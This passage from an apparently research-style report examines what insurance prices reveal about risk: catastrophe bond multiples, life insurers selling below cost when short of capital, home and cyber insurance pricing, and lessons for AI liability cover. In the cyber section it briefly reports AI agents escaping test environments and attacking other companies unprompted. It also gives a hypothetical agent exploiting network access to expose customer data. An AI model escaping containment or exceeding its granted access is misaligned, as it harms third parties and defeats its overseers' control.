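Experience after 2008 seemed to support this. Bond margins rose steeply after Katrina but did not respond strongly to hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria in 2017, even though these caused record losses. Tomunen's estimates imply a margin of 1.3 points in June 2017 and 1.1 a year later. The specialist funds had quickly raised new money to replace what they had lost. In the study's published version, Tomunen (2025) concludes that margins fall and become less sensitive to disasters when the funds have better access to outside capital.

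But that access can disappear. Some investors withdrew after Hurricane Ian, and the average multiple reached its highest second-quarter level, 4.82, in 2023, despite more than a decade of growth in alternative capital. Interest rates may explain much of the contrast with 2017. Tomunen links the earlier inflow to pension funds seeking better returns when safe investments paid very little. By late 2022, government bills paid several percent, so investors who had just lost money on hurricanes had less reason to stay.

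Losses can also tie up capital that investors have not formally lost. Most bonds now pay according to the sponsor's own claims, which take time to settle, and the collateral may have to stay in place until then. Twelve Securis, a fund manager writing in Artemis' report, warns that a major catastrophe may likewise force investors in private reinsurance contracts to leave their money in place beyond the planned date. Capital held this way can't support new cover when prices are highest.

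In a soft market, capital may instead stay too long. Lane and Beckwith contrast most funds with Berkshire Hathaway, which sells reinsurance when prices are high and pulls back when they are low. A fund that stopped buying would lose its clients, and perhaps its place in the queue for bonds when prices recovered. So most funds keep buying bonds they think pay too little for the risk. AM Best saw some investors take profits in 2026 instead of reinvesting, but record sales of new bonds suggest that others more than replaced them.

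Money from outside investors has probably reduced the effect of moderate disasters on the price of cover. It has also made that price depend on pension funds' other investment opportunities, which are even less related to AI risk than hurricanes are.

### Bonds and other insurance can be out of step

The catastrophe bond market is a poor guide to conditions in other insurance markets. The first soft market that Lane and Beckwith identify in these bonds began in 2002, when commercial insurers were still raising prices and excluding terrorism after the September 11 attacks. Someone who used bond multiples to correct a liability premium that year would have assumed that capital was cheap and attributed too much of the premium to risk.

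A similar gap appeared at the 2026 renewals. Property catastrophe reinsurance became much cheaper, but Schneider reports that prices for casualty reinsurance, which covers liability claims, mostly rose. AI liability cover would count as casualty insurance. Casualty prices rose because claims costs did, so the increases show only that price changes in one market are a poor guide to those in the other, not that capital for casualty was scarce.

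Even contracts on the same disasters can have different prices. Twelve Securis notes that bonds and private reinsurance contracts adjust at different speeds after a catastrophe, because different investors buy them and they renew at different times. AM Best finds that returns have fallen less on private deals than on bonds.

### When the modelled loss is wrong

A bond's multiple (its spread divided by its expected loss) is only as reliable as the estimate of expected loss, and for many years hurricane bonds had two such estimates. Lane traces the practice to 2006, when the modelling firm EQECAT gave investors in a bond called Calabash Re one estimate based on long-run sea temperatures and another based on the warmer Atlantic of recent years. Other modellers soon did the same. In the models, warm water made losses about 25% more frequent but did not change the size of the loss from a typical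 hurricane. A bond with a spread of 6% and a standard expected loss of 2% therefore had a warm-water expected loss of 2.5%, which gave it a multiple of 3 on the standard estimate and 2.4 on the warm-water estimate.

By 2025 the two estimates of frequency were only about 9% apart, and some of those who circulate prices had gone back to quoting a single expected loss. It was apparently the warm-water one, though they don't always say which. Someone who joined the old standard figures to the new ones would see the multiple fall by about 8% even if neither the price nor the weather had changed.

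Doubts of this size can't account for the largest swings in margins. After Katrina, margins rose by about 3.5 points in a year, while the warm-water adjustment adds only about 0.6 points for a bond with an expected loss of 2.3%. Investors may have feared that even the revised models were too optimistic, and readers can't tell from a multiple whether it reflects that fear or a demand for higher returns.

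Tomunen compared the models' predictions with actual losses for a hypothetical investor who kept $1,000 in an equal mix of single-disaster bonds every year from 2003 to 2019. The models predicted total losses of $198, and the actual total was $168. If true expected losses had equaled the whole spread, the chance of losses that low would have been only 2.4%. So underestimated risk can't explain the entire margin on average, although it might explain part of the rise in a particular year.

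Smaller errors are almost impossible to detect, because disasters are so rare. Tomunen estimates that it would take another 289 years of data to rule out an error of more than half a percentage point in the expected loss. With an error of up to that size, the true multiple for Lane and Beckwith's bonds could be anywhere between about 1.8 and 2.6, rather than 2.13.

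## Insurers with different finances selling the same cover

Errors in the estimated risk matter much less when economists compare two insurers selling the same policy at the same time. If a 40-year-old man asks both for life insurance, his chance of dying is the same for both, so a gap between their quotes has to come from the insurers. Economists have made such comparisons mostly in life and home insurance, where many companies sell nearly identical contracts.

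### Life insurers in the 2008 crisis

Koijen and Yogo (2012), in *The Cost of Financial Frictions for Life Insurers*, studied more than 50,000 prices that US life insurers quoted between 1989 and 2011. The most useful are for term annuities, which pay a fixed income for a set number of years in return for a lump sum. The payments continue even if the buyer dies, so the insurer has no risk to estimate. A term annuity costs the insurer as much as the Treasury bonds that would produce the same payments, and Koijen and Yogo define the markup as the percentage by which the price exceeds that cost.

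Life insurers ordinarily earn a markup of 6% to 10% on annuities. In November 2008 the average markup on 30-year term annuities was −15.7%, so insurers were selling them for much less than the bonds would have cost. In July 2007 Allianz charged $18.56 for an income of $1 a year over 30 years. By December 2008 it charged $13.75, even though lower interest rates had made the promise more expensive to keep, and by May 2009 the price was back to $18.23. Markups also fell to −19% on annuities that last for life and −57% on life insurance. (The last figure exaggerates the discount, because it assumes that nobody ever drops a policy. Insurers usually gain when someone does.)

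These insurers had just lost a lot of money, partly on guarantees they had sold with earlier annuities. Under the capacity-constraint model, we would expect them to charge higher prices.

### How selling at a loss can raise reported capital

Regulators and rating agencies judge an insurer by its reported capital, which is its assets minus its reserves (the amount it records for future claims). State rules set how life insurers calculate those reserves. For annuities, the insurer discounts all future payments at a single official interest rate, which depends on the average yield of corporate bonds over the previous year. Treasury yields dropped sharply in late 2008, but the official rate did not fall with them.

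Suppose the true interest rate is 3% and the official rate is 6%. An income of $1 a year for 30 years costs $19.60 today, but the insurer records a reserve of $13.76, or 70 cents per dollar of true cost. For a five-year annuity the reserve is 92 cents per dollar, because the difference between the rates has less time to compound. The table compares reserves calculated from these illustrative rates with the average markups Koijen and Yogo found in November 2008.

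| Length of annuity | Reserve per dollar of true cost (illustrative) | Average markup, November 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $0.92 | −1.1% |
| 10 years | $0.86 | −4.0% |
| 20 years | $0.77 | −8.5% |
| 30 years | $0.70 | −15.7% |

The reserve for a 30-year annuity was lowest in January 2009, at 73 cents per dollar of the annuity's value. An insurer that sold an annuity worth $100 for $90 at that point lost $10, but its reported capital rose by $17 because its assets grew by $90 and its reserves by only $73.

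The insurer would gain even more reported capital per policy at its usual price of, say, $107, but it cuts the price to sell more policies. Suppose it can sell 1,000 annuities at $107 or 6,000 at $90. At the higher price it makes a true profit of $7,000 and adds $34,000 to its reported capital. At the lower price it makes a true loss of $60,000 but adds $102,000. Cutting the price therefore gives it an extra $68,000 of reported capital but leaves it $67,000 worse off in true profit. That is a bad trade for a healthy insurer, but it may be worth it for one about to lose its credit rating.

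Koijen and Yogo define the shadow cost of capital as the profit an insurer will give up for one more dollar of reported capital. They estimated it at $2.32 for the average company between November 2008 and February 2009 in their 2013 draft, and at $0.96 in November 2008 in the final version (Koijen and Yogo 2014). Because the estimate changed so much, the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

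In simplified form, the pricing rule in the draft is

price = usual price × (1 + λr) / (1 + λ),

where λ is the shadow cost and r is the reserve per dollar of true cost. If λ is zero, the insurer has enough capital and charges its usual price. If λ is 1 and r is 0.73, the price falls by 13.5%. But r is not always below 1. For 30-year annuities it was 1.20 in November 1994, and with the same λ the price would then have risen by 10%. So a shortage of capital can push a premium either way, depending on whether one more sale adds to reported capital or uses it up. (Insurers also need some capital on top of their reserves, so the switch actually comes when r is slightly below 1.)

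Koijen and Yogo use this rule to reconcile their result with Froot and O'Connell's finding that reinsurance prices rise after losses. US property and liability insurers must hold reserves above the true cost of claims, mainly because they generally can't deduct the interest they will earn before paying. If a claim of $100 is due in five years and the interest rate is 4%, its true cost is $82 and r is 1.22. At a shadow cost of 1, the price would rise by 11%.

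### Could something else explain the discounts?

Annuity buyers may have feared that their insurer would fail, in which case lower prices would fit the insolvency-risk models better. Koijen and Yogo give reasons to doubt this. State guaranty funds protect annuities up to a limit, $250,000 in California, yet larger contracts were no cheaper per dollar of income. At least 84% of life insurers' assets were fairly safe, so even if an insurer and the guaranty fund both failed, buyers should have lost no more than about 16%. MetLife discounted its longest annuities by more than that. Insurers also offered no such discounts in the Great Depression, when fear of default was even greater but reserve rules gave them no reason to sell cheaply.

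The discounts grew with the length of the contract and disappeared after February 2009, when the gap between reserves and true costs narrowed. A price war could also push prices below cost, but it would not easily explain these patterns. Insurers with worse finances also cut prices more. Allianz's US life insurer, which had lost 3% of its assets in 2008 and fallen below the capital guideline for its rating, reduced the price of 20-year annuities by 17.6% in a year and a half. MetLife's US life insurer, which had lost 9%, increased the amount of annuities it issued by 231% between 2007 and 2009.

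Insurers also rebuilt their capital in more conventional ways. The most constrained insurers moved money into safer assets and received large payments from their parent companies. But the parents had reason to hesitate, because regulators can stop a subsidiary from paying the money back as dividends. MetLife's subsidiary had no permission to pay ordinary dividends from 2006 to 2009.

The main threat to the estimates is their benchmark, Treasury yields. Investors rushed into Treasury bonds in late 2008, which made every other promise of future payment look cheap by comparison. Koijen and Yogo repeated the calculation for life annuities using yields on US government agency bonds, and the average markups were still negative. Allianz's 26% price cut doesn't depend on any benchmark.

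Life insurers didn't cut every price. Variable annuities combine an investment fund with a guaranteed minimum return. *The Fragility of Market Risk Insurance* (Koijen and Yogo, 2022) reports that fees on them rose in the same crisis while sales fell. Some insurers made the guarantees less generous or stopped offering them. *From Long to Short* (Li and Wenning, 2026) finds that insurers whose variable annuities had exposed them to interest rate risk raised their markups on long-term products after the crisis. An outsider who knew only that life insurers were short of capital could not have predicted whether a particular price would rise or fall.

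### Storm damage and the price of life insurance

Almost everything changes at once in a financial crisis, so Ge (2022), in *How Do Financial Constraints Affect Product Pricing?*, uses storms instead. Many insurance groups own both a life insurer and a property insurer. A hurricane that destroys houses has almost no effect on how long the life insurer's customers will live, but it can cost the group a lot of money.

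Ge's 2016 draft, *How Do Hurricanes Affect Life Insurance Premiums?*, covers 207 life insurers and more than 390,000 price quotes from 1999 to 2013. It compares each insurer's price for a product with that insurer's average for the product and with what other insurers charged in the same month.

Property losses could come from bad management, which might affect life insurance prices too. Ge therefore predicts each group's losses from the weather. A property insurer with 10% of the cover in a state where storms did $2 billion of damage would have a predicted loss of $200 million, however well its managers ran it.

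The draft compares two kinds of life insurance with opposite effects on the insurer's capital in the year of the sale. For a 40-year-old man who wants $250,000 of cover, the annual premium on a typical permanent policy is $2,103. That is $241 more than the insurer's expected claims and expenses in the first year, so each sale brings in capital. The annual premium on a typical ten-year policy is $394, which is $614 less than the insurer's first-year costs. The shortfall comes from spending on medical checks, commissions and paperwork, which the insurer earns back over the following years.

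A group that needs capital quickly should cut the price of permanent policies to sell more of them, and raise the price of ten-year policies because each sale ties up money it needs elsewhere. Ge finds both effects. After property losses one standard deviation larger than usual, or about 3% of the property insurers' assets, the price of permanent policies fell by an average of about $50 (1.3% of their median premium), and the price of ten-year policies rose by about $20 (2.5% of theirs).

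The price cuts had a slightly different cause from those in 2008. Insurers did not need to hold any reserve for these policies in the first two years, so an unrealistic official interest rate played no part. In both studies, though, insurers favoured whatever brought in reported capital soonest.

Simpler explanations don't explain well why the two prices moved in opposite directions. Greater demand for life insurance after storms should have raised both prices, and doubts about the insurers' financial strength should have lowered both. Ge also finds no sign that the life insurers' ratings fell. After large property losses, life insurers sent more money to the rest of their group and property insurers received more, as one would expect if the losses caused the price changes.

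The size of the effect is much less certain. When Ge uses only the losses that the weather predicts, the increase for ten-year policies is about six times as large, or roughly 15% of the median premium. When the sample includes only policies for 40-year-old men, the increase is no longer statistically significant. The result for permanent policies is based on 35 life insurers with property affiliates, compared with 97 for ten-year policies.

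Financially weaker groups reacted more strongly. In groups with above-average debts relative to their assets, the same property losses raised the price of ten-year policies by about $65, or 8% of the median. Ge's study is the clearest evidence in this literature that a loss in one kind of insurance can change the price of another kind even when the risk of the second stays the same.

### Recovering losses in another state

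In home insurance, regulation affects which customers pay after a loss. Each US state regulates its own insurance market, under the general principle that rates should not be "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory" (Weill 2023, discussing *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*). But some states make it much harder than others for insurers to raise rates.

In *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2022) use insurers' filings with state regulators and rates by ZIP code to find that, after losses, insurers in tightly regulated states change rates less often and by less. They compensate by raising rates in states with looser rules. Oh and colleagues also find that rates reflect risk less closely over time, and least closely in the most restrictive states.

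Suppose an insurer loses an extra $10 million in a state that strictly regulates rates and lets it recover only $4 million by raising them. If it spreads the other $6 million over 30,000 customers in a second state, each pays $200 more. Someone who looked only at the second state's premiums would think its houses had become riskier to insure.

A shortage of capital can explain why the insurer would wait for a loss before raising those rates, even if customers in the second state would have paid $200 more all along. After the loss, the insurer values money today more highly and is more willing to lose customers to get it. If its rivals have suffered similar losses, it may not lose many.

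The main threat to this interpretation is that insurers learn from losses. A wildfire in a strict state may convince an insurer that wildfires are more dangerous everywhere, and it will raise its rates wherever regulators allow it. That would produce the same pattern without any transfer of costs between states. The *Journal of Finance* version of *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* adds a comparison of houses a few miles apart across state borders, which face similar weather under different rules. This is good evidence that regulation separates rates from risk. It is weaker evidence against learning, because an insurer that now thought wildfires were more dangerous would want to charge more on both sides of the border but could do so only on one.

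### Home premiums and the cost of reinsurance

A shortage of capital can also reach homeowners through reinsurers. Keys and Mulder (2024), in *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk*, study more than 74 million US home insurance premiums from 2014 to 2024. Homeowners often pay their lender one monthly sum for the mortgage, property tax and insurance, and NBER's *Housing, Climate Risk, and Insurance* explains how the researchers separate out the insurance premium. If a household pays $2,400 a month, including $1,700 for the mortgage and $450 for tax, the remaining $250 is insurance, or $3,000 a year.

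In an earlier version of their paper, Keys and Mulder report that average premiums rose 33% between 2020 and 2023, or 13% after inflation. The increase was largest in disaster-prone places. In 2023, insurance cost $500 more for a house whose disaster risk was one standard deviation above average, compared with $300 more a few years earlier. Using data to 2024, they find that the effect of disaster risk on premiums doubled.

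To find out how much of this came from reinsurance, they use differences in exposure to hurricanes and wildfires, which damage many houses at once. An insurer needs far more reinsurance for such losses than for those that affect only a few houses at a time. Suppose two houses each have expected damage of $1,000 a year. For the first house, the insurer passes on $500 of expected hurricane losses to a reinsurer, which charges twice that amount. If the reinsurer begins to charge three times the expected loss, the insurer's cost rises by $500 a year. The second house has no hurricane risk, so the cost of insuring it stays the same.

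Keys and Mulder conclude that a repricing of catastrophe risk in global capital markets sped up the change in premiums. NBER's *Disaster Risk and Rising Home Insurance Premiums*, which summarizes an earlier version of their paper, calls rising reinsurance rates the main factor. Keys and Mulder's more cautious wording seems better, because part of the rise in reinsurance prices may have come from higher estimates of disaster probability, which would have raised premiums most in the same places.

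Mortgage payments also show what households spent on insurance, which differs somewhat from the price of a fixed amount of cover because building costs rise and some households accept higher deductibles.

### From standard policies to negotiated ones

AI liability cover needs far more capital relative to expected claims than an annuity does, and this difference matters most for the direction of the price change. For interest rate risk on annuities, a rating agency's guideline required a strong life insurer to hold extra capital of only about 1% to 6% of reserves. The insurer in the first section set aside $40 million for a $100 million AI policy, or 20 times the expected loss of $2 million. Because each such policy uses up far more capital than its premium brings in, an insurer short of capital would normally raise the price or decline to sell, as property insurers do after a hurricane.

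The price could instead fall, because liability insurers estimate their own reserves and AI has almost no claims history that could prove an optimistic estimate wrong. Suppose an insurer reserves only $1 million for claims on a policy and sells it for $1.5 million. If regulators and rating agencies also require little extra capital, the insurer's reported capital rises by $0.5 million, even though it will lose $0.5 million on average. A weak insurer would have the most to gain from selling AI cover on these terms, and an outsider might take the low premium as good news about AI safety.

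Ge's result probably carries over better than the others, because it depends on the group sharing its capital rather than on anything peculiar to life insurance. A company that insures AI developers may also insure houses, factories and ships. Knox and Sørensen find that property and casualty insurers, like life insurers, charge less when they expect higher returns on their investments. Two insurers could agree about an AI developer's risk and still quote different premiums because one holds higher-yielding bonds.

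State regulators also have less control over large commercial policies than over home insurance. If insurers recover losses wherever they are free to raise prices, AI developers could be paying for some losses on houses. But Oh and colleagues compare states within a single line of insurance, so their study doesn't show that insurers shift costs from homeowners to companies. A developer with several willing insurers could also refuse to pay the higher price.

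Negotiation makes the premium less informative. A life insurer publishes a price for a standard contract, but an insurer negotiating with an AI developer can change the terms instead of the premium. Several insurers may also share one large policy on the same terms, leaving no price differences to study. The developer would also care more than an annuity buyer about whether its insurer could pay, since a state guaranty fund would cover little or nothing of a $100 million claim. The insolvency-risk models may therefore fit AI cover better than they fit annuities.

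Comparisons between insurers also leave out price changes common to all of them, which are part of what an outsider most needs to know. Ge subtracts the average price of each product in each month, so the results would not show a capital shortage that raised every insurer's price by the same amount. The estimated changes of a few percent describe one group that has had a worse year than its rivals, and prices could move much further after a shock to the whole industry. Suppose an insurer that has just paid for a hurricane quotes $6 million for an AI policy. If five others quote $4 million, its finances are a likely reason for the difference, but if they also quote $6 million, comparing the quotes won't reveal whether the cause is AI or the hurricane.

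## Cyber insurance prices since 2020

Price changes common to all insurers are easier to study in the history of a market similar to AI insurance. The closest is cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) discusses what AI insurers can learn from it. In both markets, the technology changes faster than insurers can collect claims data, and a single failure could hurt many policyholders at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so a defect in one of those models could affect many deployments.

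Cyber insurers also depend heavily on a few reinsurers. According to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, insurers passed 50% to 65% of their cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2022. The five largest cyber reinsurers have about 62% of the market. If one or two of them cut back, cover could become scarce even if the rest of the insurance industry had plenty of capital.

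### The ransomware surge

In 2020 and 2021, criminals made far more use of ransomware, which locks a company's data until it pays. US cyber insurance prices rose 56% in the second quarter of 2021 and 96% in the third, according to Marsh figures reported by ProgramBusiness. Marsh put the fourth-quarter increase at 130%. Each figure compares the price of renewing policies with their price a year earlier, so the three increases can't be multiplied together.

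The size of the jump depends on who measured it. Marsh reported a 96% increase for the third quarter, while a survey of brokers in Insurance Insider US's *Commercial P&C rate increases accelerate to 8.9% in Q3* found 27.6%. Differences in the size of the brokers' clients may explain part of the gap. Risk estimates based on the two series would have differed greatly.

Marsh attributed the increases to more frequent and more expensive ransomware claims. The general hard market can explain only a small part of the increases. Commercial insurance prices worldwide rose 13% in the fourth quarter of 2021. If general conditions raised cyber prices by the same amount, factors specific to cyber insurance would have had to raise them by a further 104% to produce the 130% increase.

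That 104% doesn't measure how much more dangerous ransomware had become. According to the NAIC, US-based insurers' total premiums rose 75% in 2021 while the number of policies fell 7%, so the average premium per policy rose 88%. Greater demand alone would have increased the number of policies, so insurers must have become less willing to sell at the old prices, either because they expected more claims or because they wanted more capital behind each policy. The war in Ukraine then added to fears of many cyber losses at once (Insurance Journal, 2022), and such fears can raise premiums on their own.

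New supply arrived quickly. Surplus lines insurers, which sell unusual cover and have more freedom over prices, tripled their cyber premiums in 2021 and nearly doubled them again in 2022. Some of this growth may be existing groups moving policies between subsidiaries. AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report* points out that insurers entering in a hard market collect the high premiums without paying for old losses. Cummins and Danzon described the opposite problem, in which old claims put off new investors.

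### Falling prices and rising loss ratios

Prices stopped rising within about two years of the peak increases. The table combines Marsh's price changes with US loss ratios. The 2022 ratio comes from Aon's *2023 U.S. Cyber Market Update*, the 2023 ratio from Tokio Marine HCC (2024), and the later ratios from AM Best.

| Year | Price change from a year earlier | US loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | US: +56% in Q2, +96% in Q3, +130% in Q4 | Over 50% |
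| 2022 | Increases slow down | 45% |
| 2023 | Global prices start to fall in Q3 | 41.6% |
| 2024 | US: −5% in Q4 | 48.7% |
| 2025 | US: −3% in Q4; global: −7% in Q4 | 53.0% |
| 2026 | US: close to flat in Q1, flat in Q3; global: −4% in Q3 | Not yet available |

The 2025 loss ratio is the most important figure for anyone estimating risk from premiums. AM Best's *US Cyber* (2026) found that the ratio rose by 4.3 percentage points, its second yearly increase, to its highest level since the ransomware surge, while prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row. In *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market* (Mixides, 2026), AM Best analyst Christopher Graham said that the earlier surge in losses had raised prices immediately, whereas this time prices were falling faster.

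An 8% price cut would have raised the ratio from 48.7% to 53.0% with no change in claims, so the rise doesn't by itself mean that hacking became more costly. If prices fell by only 3%, as Marsh's fourth-quarter figure suggests, claims for the same amount of cover must have risen by about 6%.

The evidence that price cuts were accelerating is weaker than the evidence that the loss ratio rose. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) reports that AM Best found the steepest cuts in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but Marsh's US figures show the cuts shrinking over the same period. In both sources, cover was getting no more expensive while claims took up a growing share of premiums.

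Total premiums are a poor guide here too. Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) explains that their apparent growth from $7.1 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025 came mostly from the insurer Beazley moving policies from an offshore company to the US.

### Did better security justify the lower prices?

Insurers can reasonably reply that their customers had become harder to hack. In PropertyCasualty360's *The state of the cyber insurance market in 2025* (2025), Erin Halchak of Liberty Mutual credits better security practices for part of the fall in prices. NAIC reports that the average ransom paid by US clients of the broker Aon fell by 77% in 2024. Cyber insurance also remained very profitable. Insurance Business' *Moderate cyber loss could shift pricing trajectory, Howden Re says* gives an average combined ratio of about 70% for 2024, which leaves about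 30 cents of each premium dollar after claims and expenses.

If better security explained the whole fall in prices, claims would have fallen proportionally and the loss ratio would have stayed about the same. Marsh's fourth-quarter figures imply that US prices fell by 8% between late 2023 and late 2025. If claims had not changed, that would have raised the loss ratio from 41.6% to about 45%. It reached 53.0%, so claims for a given amount of cover seem to have grown by about 17%. The broker Howden estimates that global prices fell by 22% from their peak in mid-2022. Even if US prices had fallen by that much after 2023, claims would have stayed level rather than fallen.

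These figures describe the average policy, so an individual company may still have become safer. *AM Best affirms stable outlook for the global cyber insurance segment* (Mixides, 2026) reports that some large companies with good security have moved their cyber risk into captives, which are insurers they own. Their departure leaves riskier customers in the data. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* reports that insurers have also broadened their policies, for example to cover lost business when a supplier is hacked. Claims can therefore rise even if every customer's defences improve.

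The NAIC counted almost 40% more claims in 2024, while the number of policies barely changed. Multiplying premiums by loss ratios suggests that the cost of claims rose by only about 14%. Insurers closed nearly three times as many claims without a payment as with one.

A better defence of the price cuts is that cover was overpriced in 2022 and 2023, and competition brought prices closer to the cost of providing it. That seems at least partly right, but it means insurers reduced the loading, not that they saw less risk.

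Surveys and reinsurance prices give direct evidence that supply pushed cyber insurance prices down. In a survey for the third quarter of 2025, 43% of brokers saw an increase in cyber capacity, and cyber prices fell more than those of any other line (Insurance Journal, 2025). The evidence from reinsurance is clearer. *Cyber aggregate excess of loss rates fall 32%* (Lerner, 2026) covers contracts that pay an insurer once its cyber losses over a year pass a set total. Gallagher Re estimates that the price of these contracts fell by 32% in January 2026 and attributes the fall to a large oversupply. Gallagher Re's index adjusts for risk, so better security should not explain the fall, although the adjustment depends on the firm's own view of the risk.

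Higher investment returns can also lower premiums. Howden Re estimates that property and casualty insurers earning about 6% on their investments can accept a combined ratio of 102% to 103% and give shareholders a return of 11% to 12%. At 4%, they need a combined ratio of 96% to 97% for the same shareholder return. With the same claims and expenses, premiums can be about 6% lower at the higher investment return. Cyber insurers' combined ratios were still well below these levels in 2024, so they had room to keep cutting premiums.

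Better security probably prevented a larger increase in claims and helped keep insurers profitable. But unlike competition among insurers with spare capacity, it can't explain why prices fell while claims took up a larger share of premiums.

### AI attacks in 2026

Two developments in 2026 gave cyber insurers new reasons to worry. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies without direct human instruction. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) says nobody had reported damage from these incidents.

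Cyber insurance prices hardly reacted to Anthropic's unveiling of Mythos. Hemenway reports that global prices fell by 4% in the third quarter of 2026, their thirteenth straight quarterly decline, while US prices were flat. Dyson (2026) reports that US prices were already close to flat in the first quarter, before the unveiling, which is evidence against crediting AI with ending the US decline. Snape's simpler explanation, in *Cyber rates keep falling* (2026), is that rising loss ratios were making further cuts harder to obtain.

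Insurers have changed the wording of policies more than their prices. For example, a company might give an AI agent access to its network to repair security flaws, and the agent might exploit one and expose customers' data. A traditional policy might not pay, because no outside hacker was involved and the agent's initial access may have been authorised. Most insurers in Claims Journal's account were clarifying how their policies apply to such cases. Some in the industry were also discussing exclusions for cases where the failure of one model harms many organisations. Premiums alone would not show such a change, as with the terrorism exclusions after 2001.

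Stable prices are only weak evidence that AI has left cyber risk unchanged. AI helps defenders as well as attackers, so insurers may have expected the two effects to roughly cancel out. But several insurers seem to be waiting for claims before changing prices. Christopher Burgess of the insurer Markel told Dyson that the feared mass claims from AI-discovered flaws had not yet appeared in significant numbers. David Warr of QBE expected prices to respond if claims kept becoming more frequent. Premiums set this way follow losses, so they give little warning of them.

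Large losses may not raise prices either. In 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month and cut off income for many of its suppliers. Cyber insurance prices kept falling, which Dyson attributes partly to some of that year's victims having little or no insurance. An AI incident could also do great damage but barely affect premiums if the victims were uninsured.

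### The extra charge for a new risk

Cyber catastrophe bonds, first sold to the public market in 2023, show how much investors charge for a risk they don't know well. Beazley's bonds allow the closest comparison over time. According to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*, the bonds Beazley sold in 2024 had an average expected loss of 1.15% and an average spread of 12.25%, while those it sold in late 2025 had an expected loss of 1.39% and a spread of only 8.83%.

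Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports AM Best's figures for individual bonds. Beazley's multiples fell from 10.5–11.3 in 2024 to 5.1–8.5. Chubb's fell from 6.7 to 5.4, even though its new bond covers losses added up over a year, which AM Best would have expected to raise the multiple. The average multiple for property bonds in 2025 was 2.97.

The higher expected loss explains part of the decline for Beazley, but the margin above expected loss also fell by a third, from 11.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Margins on property bonds were falling too, so cheaper capital in general probably contributed.

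The rest may come from investors' growing familiarity with cyber risk. At first they had little claims history and few reasons to trust the cyber models, so they may have assumed that the true expected loss was much higher than the stated one. If they thought it was 4% in 2024, a spread of 12.25% was only about 3 times their expected loss, which is close to the usual multiple for property. If they had become more confident by late 2025 and thought it was 3%, a spread of 8.83% was again about 3 times their expected loss. The spread would then have fallen by more than a quarter with no change in the threat from hackers or the cost of capital.

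Investors may also charge for the work of learning about a new risk, and for the chance that slow claims will tie up their money. Gallagher Securities, which arranges such bonds, says this "innovation premium" has disappeared. Artemis disagrees, because cyber bonds still pay much more than property bonds with similar expected losses. AM Best says that Beazley and Chubb had told investors more about their policies and models. Greater openness can lower the price investors charge without changing the risk, and the same could happen with a first AI bond.

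There are still too few new cyber bonds to tell whether Mythos changed investors' minds. S&P Global Ratings counted only one in 2026 by mid-July, a $35 million deal from Hannover Re that pays out after major cloud outages. Plentiful capital had made ordinary reinsurance cheap, so most sponsors had little reason to sell bonds, and observers had few new prices to study.

### Inferring losses from filed prices

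Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, tried to infer cyber losses from insurance prices, as others hope to do for AI. They used 26 sets of rates that insurers filed with the Californian regulator between 2008 and 2018. Each set contains a base rate and factors that adjust it for the limit, the deductible and the customer. They calculated 6,828 prices from these filings for an imaginary retailer with $50 million in annual revenue.

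The method relies on how prices change with the amount of cover. In one filing, a policy for this retailer with a $1 million limit and a $25,000 deductible costs $4,964. Doubling the limit adds 13.2%, or $655. If the insurer charges its expected loss, it expects to pay $655 a year for the second million. That implies a chance of roughly 1 in 1,500 that a loss will reach that layer and use up a typical part of it. If the insurer charges twice its expected loss, the chance is about 1 in 3,000.

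Woods and colleagues did this for all the prices in a filing at once. They chose a curve for the probability of losses of each size, calculated the average payout under each policy, and compared it with the filed price. A search program then adjusted the curve to reduce the gap. They tried six types of curve, and the gamma distribution fitted best for 16 of the 26 insurers. Its average error across all 26 was 22%, even though the filed prices come from fixed formulas with no randomness.

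They then averaged the best curve for each insurer. Under the average curve, the retailer has a 2.3% chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million, and an expected loss of $428,000.

The probability is more believable than the expected loss. More than half of the $428,000 expected loss comes from losses of $1 billion to $10 billion, which one insurer's curve implies for a company with $50 million in revenue. That insurer's filed limits went no higher than $5 million, so its prices contain no information about losses of that size. The problem would be worse for AI, where the losses people most want to estimate are far above any policy limit.

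Averaging also removes only the errors that differ between insurers. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that the underwriting cycle can push prices across the whole market away from expected losses. They add that insurers may sell cyber cover cheaply to gather data or to balance their exposure to natural disasters. One insurer in their sample cut its filed price by more than 40% after nine years, and the prices alone can't show whether the insurer saw less risk or faced more competition.

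Their main simplification is to set the multiple, which they call the loading factor, to 1. They acknowledge that this overstates losses because it treats expenses and profit as claims. Anyone who knows the right multiple can easily correct for this. US loss ratios suggest a multiple of about 2.4 in 2023 and 1.9 in 2025, if reported claims are close to what insurers had expected. An unchanged premium would then imply 27% more risk in 2025 than in 2023. Cyber insurers have enough claims to make this rough correction afterwards, but AI liability cover has almost no claims history from which to calculate a multiple.

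## Insurance for AI developers

To calculate a multiple for AI cover, an outsider would need a market in which frontier developers regularly insure against large losses. In late 2026 hardly any such market exists. Developers buy ordinary business policies and some cover for AI risks, and bear the remaining risk themselves.

### What developers buy and what they bear

Trout lists three kinds of existing policy that could pay for harm done by a developer's AI. Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) covers customers' financial losses from a faulty product, such as a bug that an AI agent writes into a program. Commercial general liability insurance covers injuries and property damage, for example when a model controls a machine. A few cyber policies might pay if a developer's AI makes a data breach worse. Brokers generally expect these policies, together with AI users' own insurance,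 to pay for most kinds of AI loss seen so far.

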